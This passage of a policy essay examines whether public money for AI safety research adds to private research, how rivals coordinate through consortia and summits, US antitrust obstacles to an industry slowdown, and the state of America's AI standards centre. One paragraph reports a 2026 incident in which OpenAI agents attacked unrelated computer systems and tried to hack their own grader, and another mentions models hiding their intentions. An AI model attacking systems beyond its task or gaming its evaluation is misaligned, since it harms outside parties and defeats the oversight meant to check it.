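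Later researchers have done more to isolate the effect of public funding. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) studied 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years, and French companies from 1980 to 2015. Governments may favour industries that are already growing or struggling, which would distort a simple comparison of public and private research spending. To address this, the researchers used changes in national defence budgets, which rise and fall with events such as the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. These changes affect aerospace much more than textiles, for reasons that have little to do with either industry's prospects.

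"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10 per cent increase in public research money for an industry raised its private research spending by 5 to 6 per cent the next year. For an individual French company, the same percentage increase in public money raised private spending by 1.2 per cent, or about 85 cents for each public euro. In American aerospace, the paper estimated that $3.0 billion of defence research in 2002 led to $1.9 billion of private research. Public research money in one country also tended to raise private research in the same industry in nearby countries.

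This is good evidence that public money does not always replace private money. It is weaker evidence about AI safety, because a company that develops a fighter aircraft with public money can expect the government to buy some. Moretti and colleagues checked whether expected sales explained their results, and found that defence spending on things other than research did not predict private research. But a research contract may itself be a sign of future orders, which a grant for alignment research seldom is.

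Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, came closer to a true experiment. American officials ranked small companies that applied for energy research grants, without knowing how many in each competition would win. The companies just above and just below the cut-off were very similar, so later differences between them were probably due to the money. Among more than 4,500 companies that applied between 1995 and 2013, a grant of up to $150,000 raised patenting, weighted by how often later patents cited the work, by about 250 per cent. It also raised employment by 19 per cent and revenue by 15 per cent. In an earlier version of the research, Howell found that winners were more likely to raise venture capital afterwards, at 19 per cent against 10 per cent.

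The winners could then apply for up to $1 million more. This larger grant doubled their weighted patents, which was a much smaller effect per dollar than the first grant had, and it had no detectable effect on employment, revenue or wages. Too few companies applied for Howell to use the cut-off method, and the simpler comparison used instead probably overstates the grant's effect. Howell reports in the NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that almost 40 per cent of the first-round winners did not apply for the second grant, and that weaker companies seemed more likely to apply.

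*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found that the small grants worked best for companies that were young or short of money. Each earlier award a company had won reduced the effect on patents by about 20 per cent. For AI safety, these results support small first grants to new non-profits and start-ups more than they support payments to OpenAI or Google. The results measure effects on the recipients, not on the whole industry, so they do not rule out that the winners hired people who would have done equally good research elsewhere.

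### Higher pay instead of more research

Even if companies don't cut their own spending, a grant may produce very little research. Most research money goes on salaries, and it takes years to train a scientist. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) compared American scientists' pay with federal research spending and found that much of any increase in spending went into higher pay. It concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Companies that receive no public money also have to pay their scientists more, so they can afford fewer of them.

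Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, explained that spending is the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay, so if the number is fixed, all the extra money must go into pay. Suppose that 1,000 people can do useful alignment research and earn $300,000 each. An extra $30 million a year could employ another 100 researchers at that salary. If no more qualified people are available, the money could instead raise the pay of the existing 1,000 by 10 per cent. In that case, a survey of budgets would show the public money as fully additional, because private spending had not fallen, even though nobody had done any more research.

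Goolsbee's estimates for the American defence build-up of 1980 to 1984 were less extreme. According to Romer, federal research spending grew by 11 per cent as a share of the economy, which raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent. Moretti and colleagues found larger effects on the number of research workers than on their pay, perhaps because workers moved from other industries or countries. A government can therefore expect some extra research for its money, especially if people from neighbouring fields can retrain quickly. Grants to mathematicians and economists, like some of the Alignment Project's, may add more research than grants used to compete for people who already work on alignment.

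In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined every significant change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five large American agencies. They found that increases in non-defence research led to more innovation and higher business productivity in the long run, with implied returns of 140 to 210 per cent. Economic growth is a poor measure of safety, but returns this high would be hard to explain if public research money usually just replaced private money or raised pay.

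### Whether AI companies would have done the work anyway

A more pessimistic argument is that outside safety work leads AI companies to spend less on their own. A company funds safety until another dollar spent on it is worth no more than another dollar spent on making its models more powerful. If outsiders develop a method that the company needed anyway, it saves money and probably spends the savings on more powerful models. A visible failure, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers, makes safety worth more to the company, its customers and governments, so the company spends more on it. As failures become rarer, people worry less and spending falls again. Outsiders who prevent small failures therefore also reduce the company's own spending on safety.

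People who make this argument do not apply it to ambitious alignment research that would be useful only for much more powerful systems, since this does nothing to prevent today's failures. They also exempt ways of verifying an international treaty on AI, because no company has a commercial reason to develop them. They mostly exempt research that demonstrates misalignment too, since it makes problems more visible instead of hiding them.

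ARIA's cancelled £18 million competition is a good example of public money that might have replaced private research, since companies seemed likely to do most of the work anyway. Companies would probably also improve human feedback methods without public funding.

Outside money seems to have made company research on AI control more likely. Philanthropists paid for the original research when companies had published little or nothing on the subject, and Google DeepMind later endorsed the approach. Companies might still have had the same idea later without that funding. Public money also appears to have attracted private money to the Alignment Project, which OpenAI and Anthropic have helped fund, but nobody outside those companies knows whether they cut something else to pay for it.

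When companies increase safety spending in response to a failure, they can quickly hire testers and buy more computing power, but they can't quickly get the results of ten years of theory. Research that takes that long has to start before the failure that creates demand for it. Companies also respond only to failures that people notice and survive. A model that hides its intentions causes no alarm until it acts on them, and by then it may be too late for more spending to help.

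Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that preventing small accidents may be harmful, because accidents persuade governments to act. That is a poor basis for public policy, since small accidents hurt people and may never lead to the good law that is supposed to follow. The more useful lesson is to prioritize work that companies would not do on their own soon after the next scandal.

Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, is much more optimistic about public money. Fox, who works at a Berlin think tank, estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment. Eleven countries had set up AI safety institutes or promised to, and if each put 1 per cent of its research spending into a common fund, the total would rise almost tenfold. Such low spending limits how much public funding could crowd out, though it does not prove that public money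 would be additional. Even if all other funders withdrew, the loss would be less than $400 million from a total of nearly $4 billion. The estimate dates from March 2025, before the large philanthropic grants of 2026, so there is now more money to crowd out.

Governments could measure much better than they do whether their AI safety funding supports research that would not otherwise happen. AISI's Challenge Fund asks applicants to propose such research, but they have an incentive to say their work qualifies. The Alignment Project turned down 41 of the teams on its shortlist. AISI could find out how many of them did the research anyway, and compare teams that narrowly missed funding with teams that narrowly won it, as Howell did. Forty-one teams are too few for a precise answer, but learning that 30 of them had found money elsewhere, for example, would still be useful before the next round.

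### People, computing power and judgement

A tenfold increase in spending would be much more likely to raise researchers' wages, the problem Goolsbee identified, than to crowd out private research, because there may not be enough researchers to hire. AI companies and well-resourced non-profits do a growing share of safety research, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A university with a public grant has to compete with them for staff and may also lack computing power.

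AI agents could ease the shortage of researchers by doing some of the work, as Resolution plans. If computing power can replace researchers, public money would probably buy more research and fewer pay rises. Safety research uses a small part of the world's AI chips, so even a large public programme would barely affect their price, but it could easily raise the pay of a few thousand specialists. However, agents are likely to be most useful where progress is easy to measure, and companies already have most reason to fix the measurable failures in today's models. Companies also have the best models and plenty of computing power, so a government that pays for agents to do the same work is quite likely to replace private research.

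Deciding which research is worth doing may be harder to automate, because it can take years to find out whether a question was a good one. If agents make experiments cheaper, progress in the field will probably be limited by the number of people who can choose good questions and recognise good answers. A funder could then receive thousands of competent-looking proposals, far more than its reviewers could read carefully. Public money could pay for more reviewers, and for researchers who turn a vague worry, such as hidden intentions, into something an agent can measure and try to reduce. That work complements private research in the second sense, because it makes everyone's automated research more productive, including the companies'.

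People with this kind of judgement are scarce, so a programme that only competed for them would push up their pay. Romer proposed easing a shortage of scientists by subsidising their supply, with training grants for universities and fellowships for graduate students, rather than only subsidising employers' demand. In AI safety, public fellowships are also less likely to replace private spending, because companies have little reason to pay for training researchers who can then leave for a competitor. The main drawback is the delay, since a doctoral student who starts in 2027 will probably not finish before the 2030s.

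## What governments add by bringing rivals together

The argument's fourth premise is that governments can bring rival companies together in ways the companies can't manage themselves. This has five main uses: sharing information about failures, setting research priorities, agreeing on common tests, pooling money, and giving companies legal cover to cooperate. AI companies already do some of this on their own, so the case for government involvement depends on what they can't or won't do.

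### What companies manage without a government

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum started a fund for independent safety research with just over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. In March 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying new abilities. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) praises the Forum but notes that very few details of how the exchange works are public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether members pass on serious warnings or only harmless ones.

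In 2025 two of the members, OpenAI and Anthropic, also worked together directly by running their own safety tests on each other's models and publishing the results. No official had to arrange this, which counts against the premise that rivals need a government to bring them together. But the companies tested only models that were already on sale, so any dangerous flaw they found would already have reached the public.

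A club run by companies has two weaknesses that a government could partly correct. First, the members decide who belongs, and Felstead's list of six includes neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer. For a weakest-link problem such as careful deployment, the developers outside the club may matter most. Second, the members count only their own benefits and no one represents the public, so even a perfect consortium would do too little research, as in the five-company example.

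### Sharing information about failures

Companies can learn from a failure at a rival without suffering it themselves, but the rival may fear that disclosing it will bring lawsuits or bad publicity, or give attackers ideas. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. Other developers could learn from the OpenAI case because the evaluator METR published an investigation of it in August, but a company that sees the same behaviour in a private test can keep it to itself.

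Governments can make it safer for companies to report their mistakes. In American aviation, pilots have been able to report theirs to NASA since 1976. NASA removes the names before it publishes the lessons, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for honest errors. An industry group cannot offer the same protection because it does not control the regulator's penalties.

AI has only the beginnings of such a system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects reports from developers on how they manage risks and is working on a common format for reporting incidents. Its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, called this the most critical safety infrastructure to build now, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), which covers a February meeting in New Delhi. The format could lead to an international centre for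 responding to AI incidents, but the speakers did not settle who would govern the centre or what legal authority it would have.

The United States and China have gone a little further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Companies could not have arranged this themselves, however friendly they were with each other. But a hotline is only useful if both governments hear about incidents in time, and for that they still depend largely on the companies.

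### Research priorities and common tests

In April 2025 Singapore invited more than 100 researchers from 11 countries to agree on what safety research the world needs most. The group included staff from competing American developers and academics from China and the United States. The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus, sorts the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems after release. Singapore could bring these people together partly because it is not competing in the AI race. Its minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said in New Delhi that small states cannot dictate rules for AI that others build but can help turn science into policy. She expected a second edition of the consensus within months.

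A list of priorities doesn't fund any research, and large groups find it much easier to add topics than to remove them. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues was more useful to funders because it ranked some areas well below others. The Singapore document is useful in a different way, because it shows that American and Chinese researchers can publicly agree on which problems are worth solving before their governments negotiate about anything harder.

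Common tests have a clearer practical purpose. If every country tests models in its own way, developers have to prepare for many tests, and nobody can compare the results. In November 2024 the safety institutes of nine countries and the European Union's AI Office held the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already run a trial in which each tested Meta's Llama 3.1, to find out how to make their results comparable. In later exercises, members tested models in ten languages and then tested AI agents.

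These trials examined testing methods and did not decide whether any model was safe enough to release. They were necessary because a change in the wording of a question, or in who marks the answers, can alter a model's score, and a common standard is useless until testers know how to control for this. No single company has much reason to do such work for everybody. However, the network has no Chinese member and no power over developers. In December 2025 it took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which omits the word "safety" and describes its earlier work fairly well.

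The American institute also has a consortium, which NIST launched in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including the main developers, universities and non-profits. Members joined working groups on subjects such as red-teaming and contributed to NIST's guidance, which is the consortium's main visible product. A group this large can find out whether a draft guideline makes sense to the people who would use it, but no developer will describe a flaw in an unreleased model to 200 organisations, some of them competitors. One body can't easily serve both purposes, so governments need a small, confidential forum for sharing sensitive information and a large, open one for guidelines.

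### The AI summits

The best-known forums are the international AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England.

| Summit | Main results besides a declaration | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain and the United States announced safety institutes, and governments commissioned an international scientific report | Testing before release depended on companies' consent |
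| Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen companies promised to publish safety plans, and governments agreed to link their institutes | The promises had no legal force |
| Paris, February 2025 | A new foundation for AI in the public interest, with $400 million to start | The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Developers promised to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages | Safety was one theme among many |

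The scientific report is probably the summits' most useful product, because it lets governments that disagree about policy at least start from the same description of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio chairs the group of about 100 experts who write it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. A company could not have produced the report, because readers would have suspected the company of playing down its own risks.

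The summits have been much less successful at keeping attention on safety. Bletchley was mainly about the most dangerous risks of advanced AI, while Paris and New Delhi gave more room to investment and sharing benefits. Some of the safety work has moved outside the main summits. AI Safety Connect, the group that organised the February meeting in New Delhi, now meets twice a year because its founders think an annual summit is too slow. The next summit will be in Switzerland in 2027.

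Two speakers in New Delhi doubted that meetings of governments could do enough. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, said that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. Malaysia has helped set up a safety network for South-East Asia, and Deo wanted the network to have permanent institutions. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, saw the danger in the "cut-throat race" among the leading developers. He thought investors had lost most of their influence over these companies, because the companies can now raise money from so many others. If so, agreement among ministers does not by itself slow the race, which is between companies.

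### SEMATECH and the pooling of money

Rival companies can share the cost of research by paying into a grant fund, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the Alignment Project, and leaving the work to others. They can also run a joint laboratory, which avoids more duplicated effort but requires them to trust each other. The best-studied government attempt at a joint laboratory was in the chip industry.

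In the mid-1980s American chipmakers were losing market share to Japanese competitors. Fourteen of them, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed a consortium called SEMATECH in 1987, with a laboratory in Austin, Texas. The Defense Department paid about $100 million a year, roughly half of the budget, and the members paid the rest according to their sales.

SEMATECH first planned to develop manufacturing processes that all its members could use. But the members did not want to reveal their own best processes, so the consortium turned to improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers. AI developers would probably also be reluctant to share training methods, which give them an advantage over one another, but they might be willing to share the cost of better security for model weights or better software for monitoring agents.

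American chipmakers recovered in the early 1990s. SEMATECH may have helped, but so may a trade agreement with Japan, Japan's economic slump and the success of Intel's processors. SEMATECH's effect on its members' research spending is easier to measure. In a 1996 study, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared members' spending with that of other American chip companies, before and after SEMATECH began. They estimated that membership led companies to cut their research spending by about 9 per cent, or some $300 million a year in total.

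On a pessimistic reading, this is crowding out. Taxpayers contributed $100 million a year to increase research, and the members responded by spending less. On an optimistic reading, the members had been duplicating one another's research and stopped. Suppose five companies each spend $10 million on identical secret research. If a consortium instead spent $30 million on research they all shared, total spending would fall by 40 per cent, but each company would have three times as much research to use.

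Irwin and Klenow leaned towards the optimistic reading, but saw that it weakens the case for the subsidy, because companies that save so much by cooperating have good reason to pay the whole cost themselves. This is roughly what happened after 1996, when SEMATECH stopped taking federal money and continued without it. The government may still have been needed at the start, when nobody knew whether rivals could work together. If so, its most valuable contribution was bringing them together, not the annual payment.

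The estimate doesn't show which interpretation is right because it measures spending rather than discoveries. The companies that stayed out were also mostly smaller than the members and may have been growing for other reasons. A government that funds an AI safety consortium could get clearer evidence by listing members' existing projects at the start, so that it can later distinguish abandoned research from avoided duplication.

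Safety research also differs from chipmaking in who benefits. SEMATECH's members could sell better chips and had a common foreign competitor, so they wanted the consortium to succeed. Much of the benefit of safety research goes to the public, and AI companies might well spend any savings from a consortium on more powerful models.

### Why rivals who agree can be sued

SEMATECH needed protection from competition (antitrust) law because agreements between competitors can violate it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains how this would apply to AI developers.

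A court first asks whether there was an agreement. A developer that decides alone to delay a model over safety concerns has made no agreement and broken no rule. If its competitors notice and do the same, that is generally still lawful. But an informal understanding can count as an agreement, even without a signed contract.

The court then asks what kind of agreement it was. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal "per se", which means the companies cannot defend themselves by showing that they had a good reason. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

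Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, since Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers could not rely on that leniency.

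Finally, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all sue to enforce antitrust law. Customers can sue too, and if they win, the company has to pay three times the damage. A president who likes an agreement can tell federal officials to leave it alone, but can't stop a customer or a state from going to court.

Joint research is legally much safer than an agreement on pace because it does not keep anything from customers. Five developers that design a test for deception together can each go on selling whatever they like. If they agree to delay their next models by six months, customers have to wait for better products, and such limits on output are among the things the law most firmly forbids. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most joint testing, incident reporting and model development for safety research.

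Companies can still turn lawful cooperation into unlawful cooperation by accident. Two developers who agreed not to undercut each other's prices, so that both could afford safety research, would be fixing prices. If they agreed that one would serve only businesses and the other only consumers, to avoid duplicating work, they would be dividing the market. Exchanging launch dates is risky too, because a company that knows its rival won't release anything until spring has less pressure to compete before then. Even testing a competitor's unreleased model may reveal when the competitor plans to sell it.

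How a pause is designed therefore makes a large legal difference. Felstead compares four versions from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities and other developers stop work on similar models:

- If every developer decides for itself, under public pressure, there is little legal risk, but nobody can count on the others.
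- If the developers sign a contract to pause, a court may well find it automatically illegal.
- If each developer separately hires the same auditor, and the auditor tells all of them when to stop, they have a better defence. But one company's failure still keeps another company's product off the market.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it is not a violation.

An effective pause needs firm commitments, warnings to the other companies, inspections and penalties for cheating. These are also evidence of an agreement among competitors, so a pause without them is legally safer but more likely to collapse.

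### What the law already allows

In the United States, companies that cooperate at the government's invitation can still break antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had worked together to raise petrol prices. The companies said federal officials had known of their plan and approved of it, but the Court held that approval by officials gave no immunity unless Congress had authorised it. A White House meeting or a voluntary accord therefore does not by itself protect AI companies. American law has several ways to give companies some protection, but most of them suit research better than a slowdown.

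Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984, worried that fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology, and broadened it in 1993. The Act requires courts to judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason rather than condemn it automatically. Members that notify the government of their venture can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss, and may recover their legal fees if they win. In Felstead's reading, the Act would probably cover developers who design red-teaming methods together or exchange technical benchmarks.

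The Act does not cover agreements that restrict what members sell, so it would not protect a pause. It also protects only companies that make or carry out a contract, which could leave out looser cooperation. Felstead proposes amending the Act to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers, through an open process subject to review.

Under existing law, a company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a review letter saying whether the department would sue. The department can reply that it would, that it does not intend to, or that it declines to say. A favourable letter states only the department's present intention and does not stop customers or states from suing. If the department declines to say, the company might be worse off, since it would have drawn attention to its plan and learned nothing. Felstead suggested in 2025 that this risk may be one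 reason no frontier developer had asked for a letter.

**Government-sponsored agreements.** Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president consult industry and arrange voluntary agreements that help the national defence. Officials sponsor and supervise these agreements. Companies that act under one have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones, so they are better protected than they would be by a review letter. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let companies cooperate in supplying protective equipment and medicines during the pandemic. This is the clearest example of legal protection that only a government can provide. An agreement to slow AI development would have to help the national defence, and an administration that sees AI as a race with China may well decide that it would not.

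From 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on how they would judge agreements among competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for groups with no more than 20 per cent of a market and for research with at least three independent rivals. The leading AI developers would probably be too large and too few to qualify. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them.

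In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC began an inquiry into possible new guidance, and the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026) extended the deadline for responses to 21 May. The FTC asked, among other things, which new technologies and business models needed guidance, giving data sharing as an example. Several respondents asked for protection for safety work among AI developers. In a March article for Lawfare, Felstead had asked the agencies to state that they would weigh good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would reassure companies about federal lawsuits, but not about private ones.

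Congress could also copy the antitrust exemption in a 2015 cybersecurity law, which let companies exchange information about threats and defences. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance that help prevent harm from frontier models. Companies could then warn each other about a new jailbreak without first consulting an antitrust lawyer. The change would be modest because it would protect shared warnings but not agreements to delay products.

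### The dispute of autumn 2026

These questions were mostly theoretical until September 2026, when Amodei proposed slowing down the improvement of AI models. He argued that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that OpenAI's runaway agents had shown what a more capable swarm might do. He wanted companies to take enough time to make models safe, without stopping training altogether, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so.

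Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what the others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The second step raises legal problems, and Amodei acknowledged that some of it would need government support. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover certain conversations about safety.

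Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman added that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. He also distinguished pacing from stopping (Constantin, 2026). He and Amodei did not necessarily disagree about the law, since Amodei wanted an exemption for talks with competitors, and a company doesn't need one to slow itself down or let evaluators in. But the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

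On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, on behalf of a larger class of customers. They say the companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which could harm paid subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want triple damages, a court order against the agreement and a jury trial.

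The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. They say the companies' concern about a waiver shows the companies knew the plan was legally risky, and that going ahead anyway shows intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and whether those concerns are sincere would matter little if the court decided that the agreement was automatically illegal.

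The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed on pace and not just on something harmless, such as admitting evaluators. Lehane's statement is evidence that the companies worked together, but not of what they decided. Companies can also reach the same view about a danger without agreeing on anything. But antitrust cases can take years, and the lawsuit may discourage cooperation long before a court rules on it. It also makes candour risky, since plaintiffs can quote a company that publicly asks whether its plan is legal.

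Some senators had supported an antitrust exemption before Amodei's essay made the idea famous. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. But the plaintiffs in the lawsuit pointed out that Congress had enacted no exemption and that no agency had ordered the companies to slow down.

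The Trump administration was hostile to AI companies' request for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for it. "Moat-digging" here means that the leading developers were accused of using safety to keep competitors out. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the companies' sincerity. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he objected to companies asking for more regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves.

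Critics of the industry's power had similar suspicions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has the most to gain if everyone slows down. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the *Washington Monthly*. They did not oppose safety talks, though, and proposed a way to structure them until Washington had better leaders.

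A slowdown that companies want for commercial reasons may still be good for the public, but because of that motive, the public should not have to trust the companies' own account of what they discuss. A narrow protection that covered named subjects, required an official to be present and expired after a fixed time would be harder for companies to abuse than a general exemption, which would also protect agreements that had little to do with safety.

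Most of the antitrust specialists on a panel questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, opposed even a narrow formal exemption but saw some value in guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competition. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies can easily change their guidance. This respondent also worried that if agencies and judges began to weigh safety against competition, they might soon have to weigh many other social goals too. Miller, a practising lawyer, took a similar view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, and thought that companies already had more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggested.

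The specialists' answer is persuasive for research, testing and warnings, which courts can probably assess under the rule of reason. It is less persuasive for an agreement on the pace of development. Guidance cannot protect companies from private lawsuits, and the 1978 engineers' case may prevent a court from considering the benefit that such an agreement is meant to bring. One panel member concluded that governments should regulate AI developers in advance instead of exempting them from competition law.

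By November, Amodei had moved in the same direction. His second essay proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and pace frontier development. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. In June, Felstead had called a legal duty the cleanest solution because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other, though he thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon.

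## Whether public bodies can do the job

The argument's fifth premise is that public bodies can pay for research and bring companies together. Proving that the market funds too little safety research does not prove that they can. An economist can calculate that $200 million is the best amount to spend, but a legislature may vote for $10 million and a ministry may spend it badly.

### Two imperfect suppliers

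Critics of government involvement argue that governments have bad incentives of their own. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be foreigners or people too young to vote, so a minister would win few votes for preventing one. Governments have neglected public debt and climate change for much the same reason. Small, organised groups also tend to lobby better than the general public. At an early Senate hearing on AI, for example, members asked about royalties for a country singer and for local news media.

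The critics worry most about military competition. Governments strictly regulated civilian nuclear power while building thousands of warheads, and they could treat AI the same way. Some recent evidence comes from Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which reports that the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

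Much of this objection concerns government control of AI development, which requires far more power than running a grant programme. A government can fund research into deception while also buying military drones, and it would still buy the drones if it cancelled the research. The more likely danger is that officials set up a research programme for safety and their successors use it for something else. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has already moved partly towards cybersecurity.

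Supporters reply that the choice is between two imperfect suppliers. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised Arrow's work on research funding for taking a "nirvana approach", which means comparing a real market with an ideal arrangement and concluding that the government should step in because the market falls short. Demsetz wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other. His rule applies equally to critics of government, because a list of government failures does not show that companies would do better.

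Who is best placed to do the work depends on the task. A company has the models and can afford the staff, but gains little by publishing a test that its product fails. A public institute pays less and has to worry about ministers, but it has no product to sell. Philanthropists have neither a product to sell nor ministers to worry about, but hardly anyone can hold them to account if they choose badly.

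### The American centre

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the American AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to NIST, its parent agency. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. The center has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since October 2026.

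The centre is very small. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for 2026, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which the centre got $10 million. These figures come from *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress urged colleagues to fund the work fully. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people, leaving nothing for computers. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the White House promised that sum in July for the use of AI in science. Even spread over ten years, it would be 50 times the centre's annual budget.

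Leadership at the US center for AI safety has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo, summarising the Wall Street Journal, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of them. The pause was supposed to last while agencies carried out an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. It left the NSA's director to decide when to share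 the results with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help an attacker, so there were good reasons to keep some results secret. But a hospital deciding which model to buy can't use classified results, and neither can a university group that wants to improve the test. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 30 June to let the centre publish again where possible. He argued that its reports helped American researchers and warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

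ABC News overstated the case when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July, and later published results on the hacking abilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The centre's more recent publications also include guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. A draft on measuring how much AI increases what people can do is open for comment until February 2027.

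The models named in these later publications are all Chinese. This is partly because anyone can download the weights of a model like GLM-5.2 and test it without permission, while a report on an unreleased American model could reveal a company's secrets. But it is also politically convenient to publish the weaknesses of a rival country's products and not those of domestic ones. The GLM-5.2 assessment does compare Chinese models with American ones, so readers learn a little about both. However, American customers mostly use American models, so those are the ones they most need an independent body to examine.

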